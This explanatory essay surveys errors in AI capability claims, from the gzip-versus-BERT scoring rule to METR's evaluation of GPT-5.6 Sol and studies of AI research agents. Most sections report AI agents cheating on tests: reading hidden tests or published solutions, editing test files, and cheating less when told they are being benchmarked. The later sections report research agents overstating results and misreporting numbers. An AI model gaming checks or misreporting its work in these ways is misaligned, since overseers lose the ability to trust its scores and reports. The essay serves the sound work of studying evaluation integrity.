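The 2023 paper *“Low-Resource” Text Classification* used a scoring rule that was too generous. It reported that gzip, a file compression program, could sort texts into categories without any training, and that this method outperformed BERT on all five datasets that differed from BERT's training data. Four of those datasets were in languages with few digital resources.

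Compression can measure similarity because gzip saves space when it finds repeated strings. If C(x) is the compressed length of a text and C(xy) is the length of two texts compressed together, the distance between them is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two texts compress separately to 400 and 500 bytes. If they share a lot of wording and compress to 600 bytes together, the distance between them is 0.4. If they have little in common and need 880 bytes, it is 0.96. To classify a new text, the method finds the labelled texts closest to it and uses their labels.

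The paper's classifier compared each new text with the two closest texts, which often have different labels. An article about a football club's finances, for example, might have one neighbour labelled "sport" and one labelled "business". The classifier had not chosen between them, but the paper's scoring rule counted the answer as correct if either label was right.

Counting a prediction as correct whenever either of two neighbours is right raises the score a lot, even when the neighbours are useless. With four equally common categories, one random guess is right 25% of the time, while at least one of two random guesses is right 1 − (3/4)², or about 44%, of the time.

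Ken Schutte pointed out the problem in a blog post. A post of 26 July 2023, also titled *Low-Resource Text Classification* (2023), reports that Schutte considered two neighbours an odd choice, because if they agree, the second adds nothing, and if they disagree, the usual solution is to use the closer one, which gives the same answer as using one neighbour. *gzip knn* (2023) adds that the published code could break ties at random, but the reported results didn't use that option.

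The team defended its rule as an upper bound, the score a method would get if it guessed every tie correctly. It had also applied the rule to other methods that rely on neighbours. But BERT doesn't rely on them, so it got one guess per text while gzip sometimes got two. Comparing gzip's upper bound with BERT's actual score therefore can't show that gzip performed better.

The error mattered because gzip's lead was small. *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* (2023) gives the scores under the generous rule:

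| Dataset | gzip | BERT | Share of ties that would erase gzip's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1% | 83.8% | 10.6% |
| Kirundi news | 90.5% | 87.9% | 5.2% |
| Swahili news | 92.7% | 89.7% | 6.0% |

The last column assumes that the classifier breaks ties at random. It would mislabel half of the texts whose ties include the correct label, so a 5.3-point lead disappears if 10.6% of the texts have such a tie.

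The same paper tested a simpler method, which compares texts by the words they share, without compression. Under the generous rule, it scored 89.3% on the Kinyarwanda news and 93.0% on the Kirundi news, slightly better than gzip on both. With one neighbour, it fell to 84.5% and 87.0%. The paper also reports the results on a Filipino dataset separately, because that dataset's training and test data appear to be identical.

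The narrower claim that a method using very little compute can do surprisingly well on some datasets still holds. This gives researchers a useful baseline that a more compute-intensive model ought to beat. But averaged over seven datasets, gzip scored 82.0% even with the generous rule, compared with 88.1% for BERT.

### A perfect score on MIT exams

In June 2023, the preprint *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* reported that GPT-4 could answer every question in a test set drawn from MIT's mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science courses. The questions came from problem sets and exams, and the test set left out those that relied on images. Within days, three MIT students published a critique based on the preprint's data and code.

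They found that some questions lacked the information needed to answer them, so a perfect score should have been impossible. For some of its attempts, GPT-4 had also received similar questions with their solutions as examples, and some of these were so close to the test question that they gave away the answer.

The grading was an even bigger problem. GPT-4 graded its own answers against the official solutions. If it marked an answer wrong, the system tried another prompt, stopping once an answer was marked correct. Someone allowed to keep guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question until told they were right would always score 100%. A lenient grader makes this worse, because a wrong answer gets several chances to pass.

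"Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models" was withdrawn over both its measurements and a dispute about permission to use the course materials. The critique showed that GPT-4's perfect score was worthless as evidence of its ability in university mathematics, but didn't establish what it would have scored in a fair test.

### Solutions that already existed

In October 2025, Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The solutions were genuine and had not been misgraded, but they had already been published. Weil had treated the problems as unsolved because a website listed them as open. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the site, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

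The baseline for this claim was existing mathematical knowledge, and Weil had relied on an incomplete record of it. A literature search would have corrected the claim before the announcement, and GPT-5 had in effect already done one. The accurate version was still interesting because GPT-5 had found papers that a specialist maintaining a list of these problems had missed, including some that would be hard to find by keyword search.

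Within a year of Weil's error, AI systems had solved major open problems themselves, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the error that language models could only retrieve other people's proofs.

### One sign error in 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 contained original proofs. According to Retraction Watch, the company withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a single sign error. One of the three addressed a question in algebraic geometry, the algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds.

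A wrong sign can invalidate a proof because later steps may depend on two quantities cancelling. If a and b are equal, a − b is zero but a + b is 2a, so an argument that depends on the result being zero fails at that step, however careful the rest is.

The number of withdrawals is a poor count of mistakes, because one error affects every paper that depends on it. Two of OpenAI's three papers relied on the same construction, which had a wrong sign. If 50 papers had used it, all 50 would have been withdrawn because of that one error.

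The withdrawals are also weak evidence about the metric, because a proof doesn't need one. A valid proof covers every case in its statement, whereas a kernel can pass its tests and still be wrong for other inputs. To refute a proof, a reader has to find a step that doesn't follow. A proof-checking program can do this if someone has translated the whole argument into its language, and it would reject a step with the wrong sign. People still have to check that the translated statement matches the original problem.

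The withdrawal removed about 0.4% of the announced manuscripts and left the other 719 in place, whereas the withdrawal of the MIT preprint left nothing of its central result. This is the most important difference between the two cases, and describing both as "AI claims that had to be withdrawn" would hide it.

### How long the errors lasted

| Claim | Who found or announced the error | How long it stood |
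|---|---|---|
| Sakana's kernels | A Twitter user who ran them | Two days |
| KernelBench's slow baseline | Researchers at Meta and Stanford | About 17 months |
| gzip beating BERT | A blogger who examined the results | Weeks after formal publication |
| Perfect score on MIT questions | Three MIT students | Days |
| Ten Erdős problems solved | The mathematician who ran the list | About a day |
| Three mathematical manuscripts | OpenAI announced the error | Less than a day |

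The gzip error may have lasted longer than the table suggests. *Less Is More*, a preprint by Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2022), had presented the method the year before, so the scores may have been public for months if the preprint used the same rule for ties.

KernelBench's slow baseline lasted longest. Unlike the others, it was a shared convention. The benchmark specified the same slow setting for everyone, so someone could reproduce a reported speedup exactly and still get an inflated number. The September 2025 paper, which was meant to fix KernelBench, didn't address the baseline. Azalia Mirhoseini, who had helped create KernelBench, was one of the people who eventually addressed it.

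Most of the quick corrections came from people outside the original team. Sakana had published its kernels, and the gzip and MIT teams had released code, so critics could rerun or inspect the work without asking permission. This suggests that releasing the evidence helps people find errors sooner, but these cases can't establish that. The claims were also famous, and so many people were looking that they might have found the errors just as quickly without the releases.

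The cases also can't show that outsiders are better than authors at finding errors, because there is usually no public record when a team catches a mistake before its announcement. Sakana's discarded early results are known only because the company mentioned them.

The table also doesn't show how long errors typically last, because it leaves out errors nobody has noticed. An unnoticed error from 2023, for example, would raise the average if it were added. Measuring how often announcements are wrong would require an audit.

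## What test transcripts change in the scores of AI agents

Most tests of AI agents use a scoring program that usually checks only what the agent submits. Evaluators who also read the transcripts sometimes find that an agent broke the rules to get its result, and they then have to decide how to score that run. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, this decision changed the model's score by a factor of more than 20.

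### What a time horizon measures

METR reports an agent's ability as a 50% time horizon, a metric introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the agent is expected to complete half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. An AI-generated news article by Smith confuses the two, describing the test as measuring how long a model can operate autonomously.

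To set the length of most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If t is the length of a task, h is the agent's horizon and p is its chance of success, the curve is

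ln[p / (1 − p)] = b(log₂ h − log₂ t)

The number b sets how much the success rate falls each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. For an agent with a horizon of two hours and b = 0.6, the curve gives success rates of 65% for one-hour tasks, 35% for four-hour tasks and 23% for eight-hour tasks.

These percentages are averages over different tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

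METR looks for reward hacking before fitting the curve. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the agent cheated, so its published time horizons already reflect transcript review.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of set-up. In some runs the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

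| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The choice of how to score cheating runs also changes how Sol ranks against other models. Under the standard rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It is also behind Claude Mythos Preview, which The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* puts at 16 hours or more. If the cheating runs count as successes, Sol is far ahead of both.

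The right way to score runs in which an agent cheated depends on what it would have done without the loopholes. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves four properly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the evaluators discard the runs with cheating. The 40% figure is right if the agent cheated only when it was stuck, and the 80% figure is right if it could have done all four tasks properly. Discarding the runs is fair only if the agent would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others, and it overstates the ability of an agent that cheats mainly on tasks it can't do.

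For Sol, discarding the runs also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. This is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time human work.

METR calculates the intervals by resampling tasks and runs, so they show how much the result might vary if different tasks or runs were selected, but not if cheating runs were scored differently. An interval of 5 to 40 hours rests on the assumptions that failure is the right score for every cheating run and that the reviewers found them all.

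METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. R&D World reported that OpenAI also acknowledged cases of cheating in its documentation for GPT-5.6.

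### Why a few long tasks matter so much

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on its page of horizon estimates. A model attempts each task six times, so METR's data on its performance in that range comes from about 30 runs. If the model cheats in a few of them, there may be little data left in that range for fitting the curve.

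Suppose, for example, that an agent finishes 80% of one-hour tasks and 65% of four-hour tasks, and has not been tested on anything longer. The logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 12 hours. If the agent finishes 70% of the four-hour tasks instead, the curve reaches 50% at 35 hours, and if it finishes 75%, at about 800 hours. Reclassifying a tenth of the four-hour runs from failures to successes would raise the horizon from 12 hours to 800. METR's curve is steadier because it uses many more tasks, but an estimate of 270 hours still depends almost entirely on extrapolation.

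The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. When METR enlarged its suite of 170 tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Some of the tasks that METR removed or rewrote had been easy to reward-hack or had scoring errors. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

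*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, tested how much these problems matter. The estimated rate of progress held up well, as the time it takes the horizon to double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but individual horizons changed much more. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out people who failed a task, which can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

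Time horizons can also mislead as a unit of capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. It found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model with a horizon of 270 hours wouldn't be 24 times as capable as one with a horizon of 11.3 hours.

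When a test has few long tasks, its results can understate an agent's ability as well as overstate it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post by a METR employee, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Agents had also written a browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The projects were very well specified and the results were imperfect, but they exceeded what a naive reading of the agents' time horizons would have suggested.

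### Agents that looked up the answers

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, reviewed the transcripts of its own agent tests. CAISI built a language-model tool to search them, and people checked every case of successful cheating it reported, though the tool may have missed others.

Some agents found the answers online. Cybench consists of 40 hacking-competition challenges in which the agent has to find a secret string. Past competitors have published solutions to many of them. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 succeeded by using a published solution and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. It found no such cases for the other models it checked.

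SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real bugs in open-source software. Developers have since fixed these bugs, so later versions of the code contain the answers. CAISI had given the agents internet access to install software they needed, and on two of 498 tasks o3 used it to read the later version. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but didn't properly fix the bug.

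These cases barely affect the scores. Each model attempted each task once, so marking the runs as failures would cost o4-mini one percentage point and o3 0.4 points. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 had no successful cheating of either kind on this benchmark, so their scores held up. (Opus 4 had sometimes looked at later changes to the code, but CAISI found no case in which it had seen the official fix.)

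A loophole can distort scores more when a benchmark is small. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to attack a server through a particular known flaw, had 15 tasks, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. At least five models passed some tasks without using the intended flaw, and several found the same loopholes.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one Cybench analysis tried to guess the secret string on at least one task, and none ever guessed correctly. Some models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified. This didn't help, because the scoring system restores the originals before grading, so only a transcript could show that the models had tried it.

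In response, CAISI began updating how it ran SWE-bench Verified and planned to adopt a new version of CVE-Bench, in which the developers had closed several loopholes. According to NIST, Scale AI, which also tests models, blocked access to a website that hosts many benchmarks and saw performance fall by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made common benchmarks impossible to pass without cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

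### Tests that reject correct work

CAISI was looking for successes that should have been failures. OpenAI found many errors in the opposite direction when it examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

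That percentage applies only to the 138 audited problems, 27.6% of the benchmark's 500. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. The 362 unaudited problems may also have flaws, but o3 solved them consistently, so their tests must accept at least some correct solutions.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. One test required a function with a specific name that the problem description never mentioned, so a programmer could fix the fault correctly and still fail by choosing another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description didn't specify. For example, one problem's tests covered three faults, although its description mentioned only one, in a mathematical function.

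If nobody could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so the flaws could have caused an apparent slowdown in their progress. However, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a detail missing from the description, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered this from the software's release notes.

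OpenAI then checked more widely for data leakage and found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some problems. A model that has memorised a fix doesn't need to look anything up during the test, so its transcript may look as if it solved the problem unaided. Leakage raised scores on SWE-bench Verified and bad tests lowered them, but nobody knows how large either effect was. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

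OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Software engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, put the figure at 27.4%. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

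Some of those passes may be undeserved because some tests checked too little and accepted incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Even a test that works as designed can miss things a user would care about. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than with automatic tests.

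### Full marks without doing the tasks

*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, April 2026) describes an agent that a team at Berkeley built to exploit weaknesses in eight agent benchmarks. Without solving any tasks, the agent scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

This proves that an agent could score high on those benchmarks without the ability they were meant to measure. The team built its agent to do this, so the result doesn't show that any model on the leaderboards got its score that way. CAISI's low counts suggest that few of the successes it examined came from cheating, but it examined older models, and Sol's transcripts show that a later model could cheat much more.

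Some flaws can raise an agent's score even when the agent isn't looking for them. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, which also identified the problem with KernelBench's GPU tests, found that an agent could pass some tasks on the benchmark τ-bench by doing nothing. An evaluator can easily catch this flaw by testing an agent that does nothing and checking that it scores zero. More than half of the benchmarks the paper examined had flaws in their implementation.

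### Is finding a loophole an ability?

One could argue that these agents deserve credit, because finding hidden information in an unfamiliar computer system takes skill, and an agent that completes a task in an unexpected way may be more capable than one that uses the expected method. This argument is most persuasive for CVE-Bench. One model took a server offline by overwhelming it instead of using the intended flaw, and a real attacker might not care which method worked.

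But the score was supposed to show whether the model could exploit a particular kind of flaw, and the model hadn't done that. A server in ordinary use might also have defences against the cruder attack. NIST replies that unintended solutions can stop a result from generalising beyond the test. For this purpose, it considers only what the evaluator intended to measure, not whether the model knew it was breaking a rule.

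The same reasoning applies to Sol. A horizon of 270 hours would suggest the model could often finish software projects that take a person nearly seven working weeks, but such projects usually contain no hidden answer for it to find. The runs are evidence that Sol is good at finding weaknesses in test environments, which matters a great deal to anyone trying to contain or monitor it. Evaluators can report that ability separately, with its own tasks and success rate.

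Giving credit for runs that exploit loopholes is also unfair to models that follow instructions. If two models are equally good at programming and only one cheats, the cheating model will get the higher score. But counting every cheating run as a failure can underrate a model that might have been able to do the task without cheating. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again.

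### What newer models do

Later reports suggest that the latest models cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark designed to tempt models into cheating, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5.

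The same post reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one test environment, but in only 7% when its instructions also mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. A low rate in a test may therefore overstate how honestly the model works elsewhere, much as Ofria's digital organisms stopped replicating only in the test environment. The post's author spent a few days on this work and calls it very tentative.

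Skimming the transcripts also gave the wrong answer. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations made the grader seem wrong. A closer check showed that the numbers in those explanations didn't match the ones in the model's code, and that the difference mattered. Reviewers need to compare what an agent wrote about its work with what it did.

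METR had anticipated part of this problem in its report on Sol. It was somewhat reassured because Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see and OpenAI had reported its own incidents. METR wrote that it might become more worried if a future model appeared to behave much better, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

METR has also begun to use evidence beyond its old tasks. In a pre-release evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a program can check. METR based this conclusion mainly on one task, training a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic also had the chance to review and edit the summary.

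On 20 November 2026, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did less well on tasks that required judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff didn't think any of the evaluations the models designed were useful.

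Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. Even if those two models earned their scores without any cheating, the scores could be a poor guide to whether they could do that job.

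## AI agents that overstate their own research results

In most tests of AI agents, someone other than the agent wrote the scoring program. Even the correctness check that Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer fooled was designed by other people. But an agent that carries out a whole research project may choose the metric, run the experiments and write the paper itself, and its readers may never look at the files behind the paper.

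When one AI agent runs an experiment, analyses it and writes it up, the research loses checks that a team provides without planning to. Suppose three people each do one of these jobs, and an error has a 50% chance of getting past each of them. If they work independently, the error gets past all three 12.5% of the time. If one agent does all three jobs and makes the same mistaken assumption each time, the error survives about half the time.

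An agent can also overstate its results by choosing its metric after seeing them. A method that is no better than its baseline has about a 50% chance of beating it on any single metric. With five independent metrics, it has a 97% chance of winning on at least one, and the agent can report that one.

### Fifteen research directions, 135 papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026), a benchmark released in October, tested nine AI agents on writing follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed the research directions and set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. One direction was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. There was no time limit, and the researchers restarted any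 agent that stopped before it considered its work complete, for up to five rounds.

The conditions covered integrity (whether the paper was true to what the agent had done), completeness (whether all the required material was there) and the scientist's own standard of success. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. Only three agents passed that check on any paper:

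| Agent | Papers passing the integrity check | Integrity criteria met | Other criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Six other agents | 0 of 15 each | 54.4% to 66.5% | 44.3% to 71.0% |

The most common integrity problem was a mismatch between the paper and the code, which affected 90 papers. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records, and 68 papers described work as finished when the agent had not done it. Only two papers presented numbers typed into the code as if the agent had computed them. A paper could have several of these problems.

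A paper failed if it missed a single condition, and some conditions concerned record-keeping, such as saving a dated plan before the evaluation. Only one paper met all the conditions for completeness. But 83 papers also missed targets that the scientists had set for the results. If meeting 90% of a scientist's success conditions had been enough, GPT-6 Astra would have met that standard on four papers, Opus 5.5 and Sol on three each, and Claude Fable 5 on two.

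The agents were poor at judging whether they had finished. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found lenient self-checking in 58 of them: the agent accepted a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or carried on instead of fixing it.

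Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its script for launching experiments included them at only one. The model then built a completion check from the script's list, so the check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete even though four planned experiments had never started. Comparing the results with the original plan would have exposed the gap.

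### Who judged the papers

Lee and colleagues used an AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was also the model behind the top-scoring agent. They ran it four times on every paper and counted a criterion as met only if at least three runs agreed. In a test on 52 papers, its integrity verdict was the same all four times for 86.5% of them, compared with 69.2% when Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge. However, a consistent judge could still make the same mistake every time.

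To test the AI judge's accuracy, the researchers asked the original papers' authors to review anonymised follow-ups by three of the agents. The judge agreed with all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. It agreed with 83% of the major weaknesses they named that were covered by the grading criteria, but with only 64% of their comments on scientific quality. No paper met every condition, so the comparison couldn't show whether the judge would recognise a fully successful one. It also didn't test the integrity verdicts, so the figure of 114 has less support from human reviewers than the finding that the papers fell short scientifically.

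In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same criteria. Claude passed 12 on integrity, compared with six for the official judge. It overturned seven of the official judge's 24 failures and one of its six passes. At those rates across the whole benchmark, about 50 of the 135 papers would pass instead of 21, and most would still fail. Nobody has established which judge is closer to what a human expert would decide.

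Both judges found the fewest integrity problems in papers by OpenAI's agents, followed by those by Anthropic's agents and then those by open-weight models. GPT-6 Astra's lead is therefore unlikely to come only from a judge favouring its own work.

### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

An unsupported number in a paper may be made up, or it may be a real result attached to the wrong experiment. To tell these apart, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 211 were reported results, and they traced 158 of those to the right source. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The remaining six appeared nowhere in the files, but they weren't necessarily made up, because an agent might have calculated a number without saving it.

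One agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that its files listed under the baseline.

Finding 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers in the files is weaker evidence than it looks, because a number can appear in a large set of files by coincidence. One paper reported that a method multiplied a cost by 1.57, and the match in the files was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The researchers also made numbers from the papers wrong by adding 7 to the last decimal place, and about 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. If the agents had invented all 53 numbers, and these matched at the same rate, about 47 would have appeared in the files by chance.

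The official judge's detailed verdicts are the better evidence that agents usually misreport real work. Agents failed 52% of the checks that compared the paper with the code, but only 1% of the checks for typed-in results. In typical cases, an agent reported 400 rounds of training when its logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when it had run nine. Agents would avoid many such errors by inserting numbers and settings directly from their files.

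### Flaws that agents found and left in

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for problems throughout the research process. Their collection, AutoResearchEval, contains 800 runs, in which eight combinations of a model and its controlling software each attempted 100 tasks once. The tasks came from published papers in seven scientific fields. Agents were told what was already known and what remained unresolved, but not how the original researchers had answered the question.

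Three of the most common problems were:

| Problem | Share of all 800 runs |
|---|---|
| Exaggerating findings while concealing negative results | 78.1% |
| Circular validation or reliance on shortcuts | 69.0% |
| A metric that didn't fit the research question | 68.1% |

These shares cover every run, including the 240 on tasks with a numerical target and the 560 on open-ended tasks. They overlap enough that at least 15% of runs must have had all three problems.

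One agent announced a 9.8-fold improvement in detecting objects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score had risen from 0.015 to 0.15, so neither detector worked. The ratio was correct, but presenting the result that way made a failure look like a success. In a case of circular validation, an agent was supposed to learn a system's behaviour from noisy observations. Instead, it wrote the system's known equation into its code and reproduced the simulator's output with zero error.

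Even more often, in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw during its own review and left it in. One agent compared a simple method for forecasting energy use with a neural network and reported that the simple method's error was 22.4% lower. The neural network had barely learned anything, explaining less than 8% of the variation in the data. In its review, the agent called the neural network baseline almost certainly broken and the headline finding "uninterpretable", but still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

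Invented results were less common and depended much more on the agent. They appeared in 3% of runs by the two best agents on this measure and 36% of runs by the worst.

An AI judge produced these figures too, but it could inspect the code, logs and data as well as the transcript. Fei and colleagues compared it with a judge that saw only the transcript, using 50 runs that human experts had labelled. The judge with full access found 80.7% of the problems the experts had found, compared with 63.5% for the transcript-only judge. It also raised fewer false alarms, as 85.4% of the problems it reported matched the experts' labels, compared with 70.2% for the other judge.

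Access to the files probably helped, because an agent's description of its method can look fine until someone reads the code. But the better judge also had detailed instructions and could run code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the files. The experts had refined their definitions on the same 50 runs, which may have made agreement easier.

The better judge's misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, so its total count of problems should be about 94% of the experts' count. The shares for individual problems may not be equally reliable, because Fei and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy for each one, and deciding whether a metric fits a question takes more judgement than finding a missing file.

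### Graded by the people who had done the work

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough human assessment, made up of two "shadow evaluations". In each, an agent received the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors graded its answer. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data a model for analysing tables was built to handle.

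The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in rented machines. The authors still rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The second paper overstated a negative result. After a few measurements inside the model hadn't helped, the agent concluded that no such measurement could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, compared this to a "proof by example" fallacy. In its own final review, the agent made nearly the same point, that six hand-designed statistics could not establish a general absence, but it didn't design a better experiment.

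The agents never recommended accepting their own drafts and mostly rated them a "weak reject", but their reviews were milder than the experts'. When outside AI reviewing tools gave conflicting verdicts, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited its favourable verdict in their final reports.

Kirgis and colleagues also found evidence that agents do not always oversell their results. They saw no significant reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the results were negative. Five times, a helper agent misreported a result, and the main agent caught the error before the final draft.

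The same model, Opus 4.8, had failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*. Kirgis and colleagues' results may differ because they asked for the helpers' work to be double-checked, because they defined misconduct more narrowly, or by chance, since they studied only two papers.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher. Some of the study's leaders were also known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. The team released its reviews and repeated the experiment on tabular models with GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced similar failures.

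### Selected results and unquestioned metrics

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. According to its *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both agents overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are poor evidence that they could have invented it.

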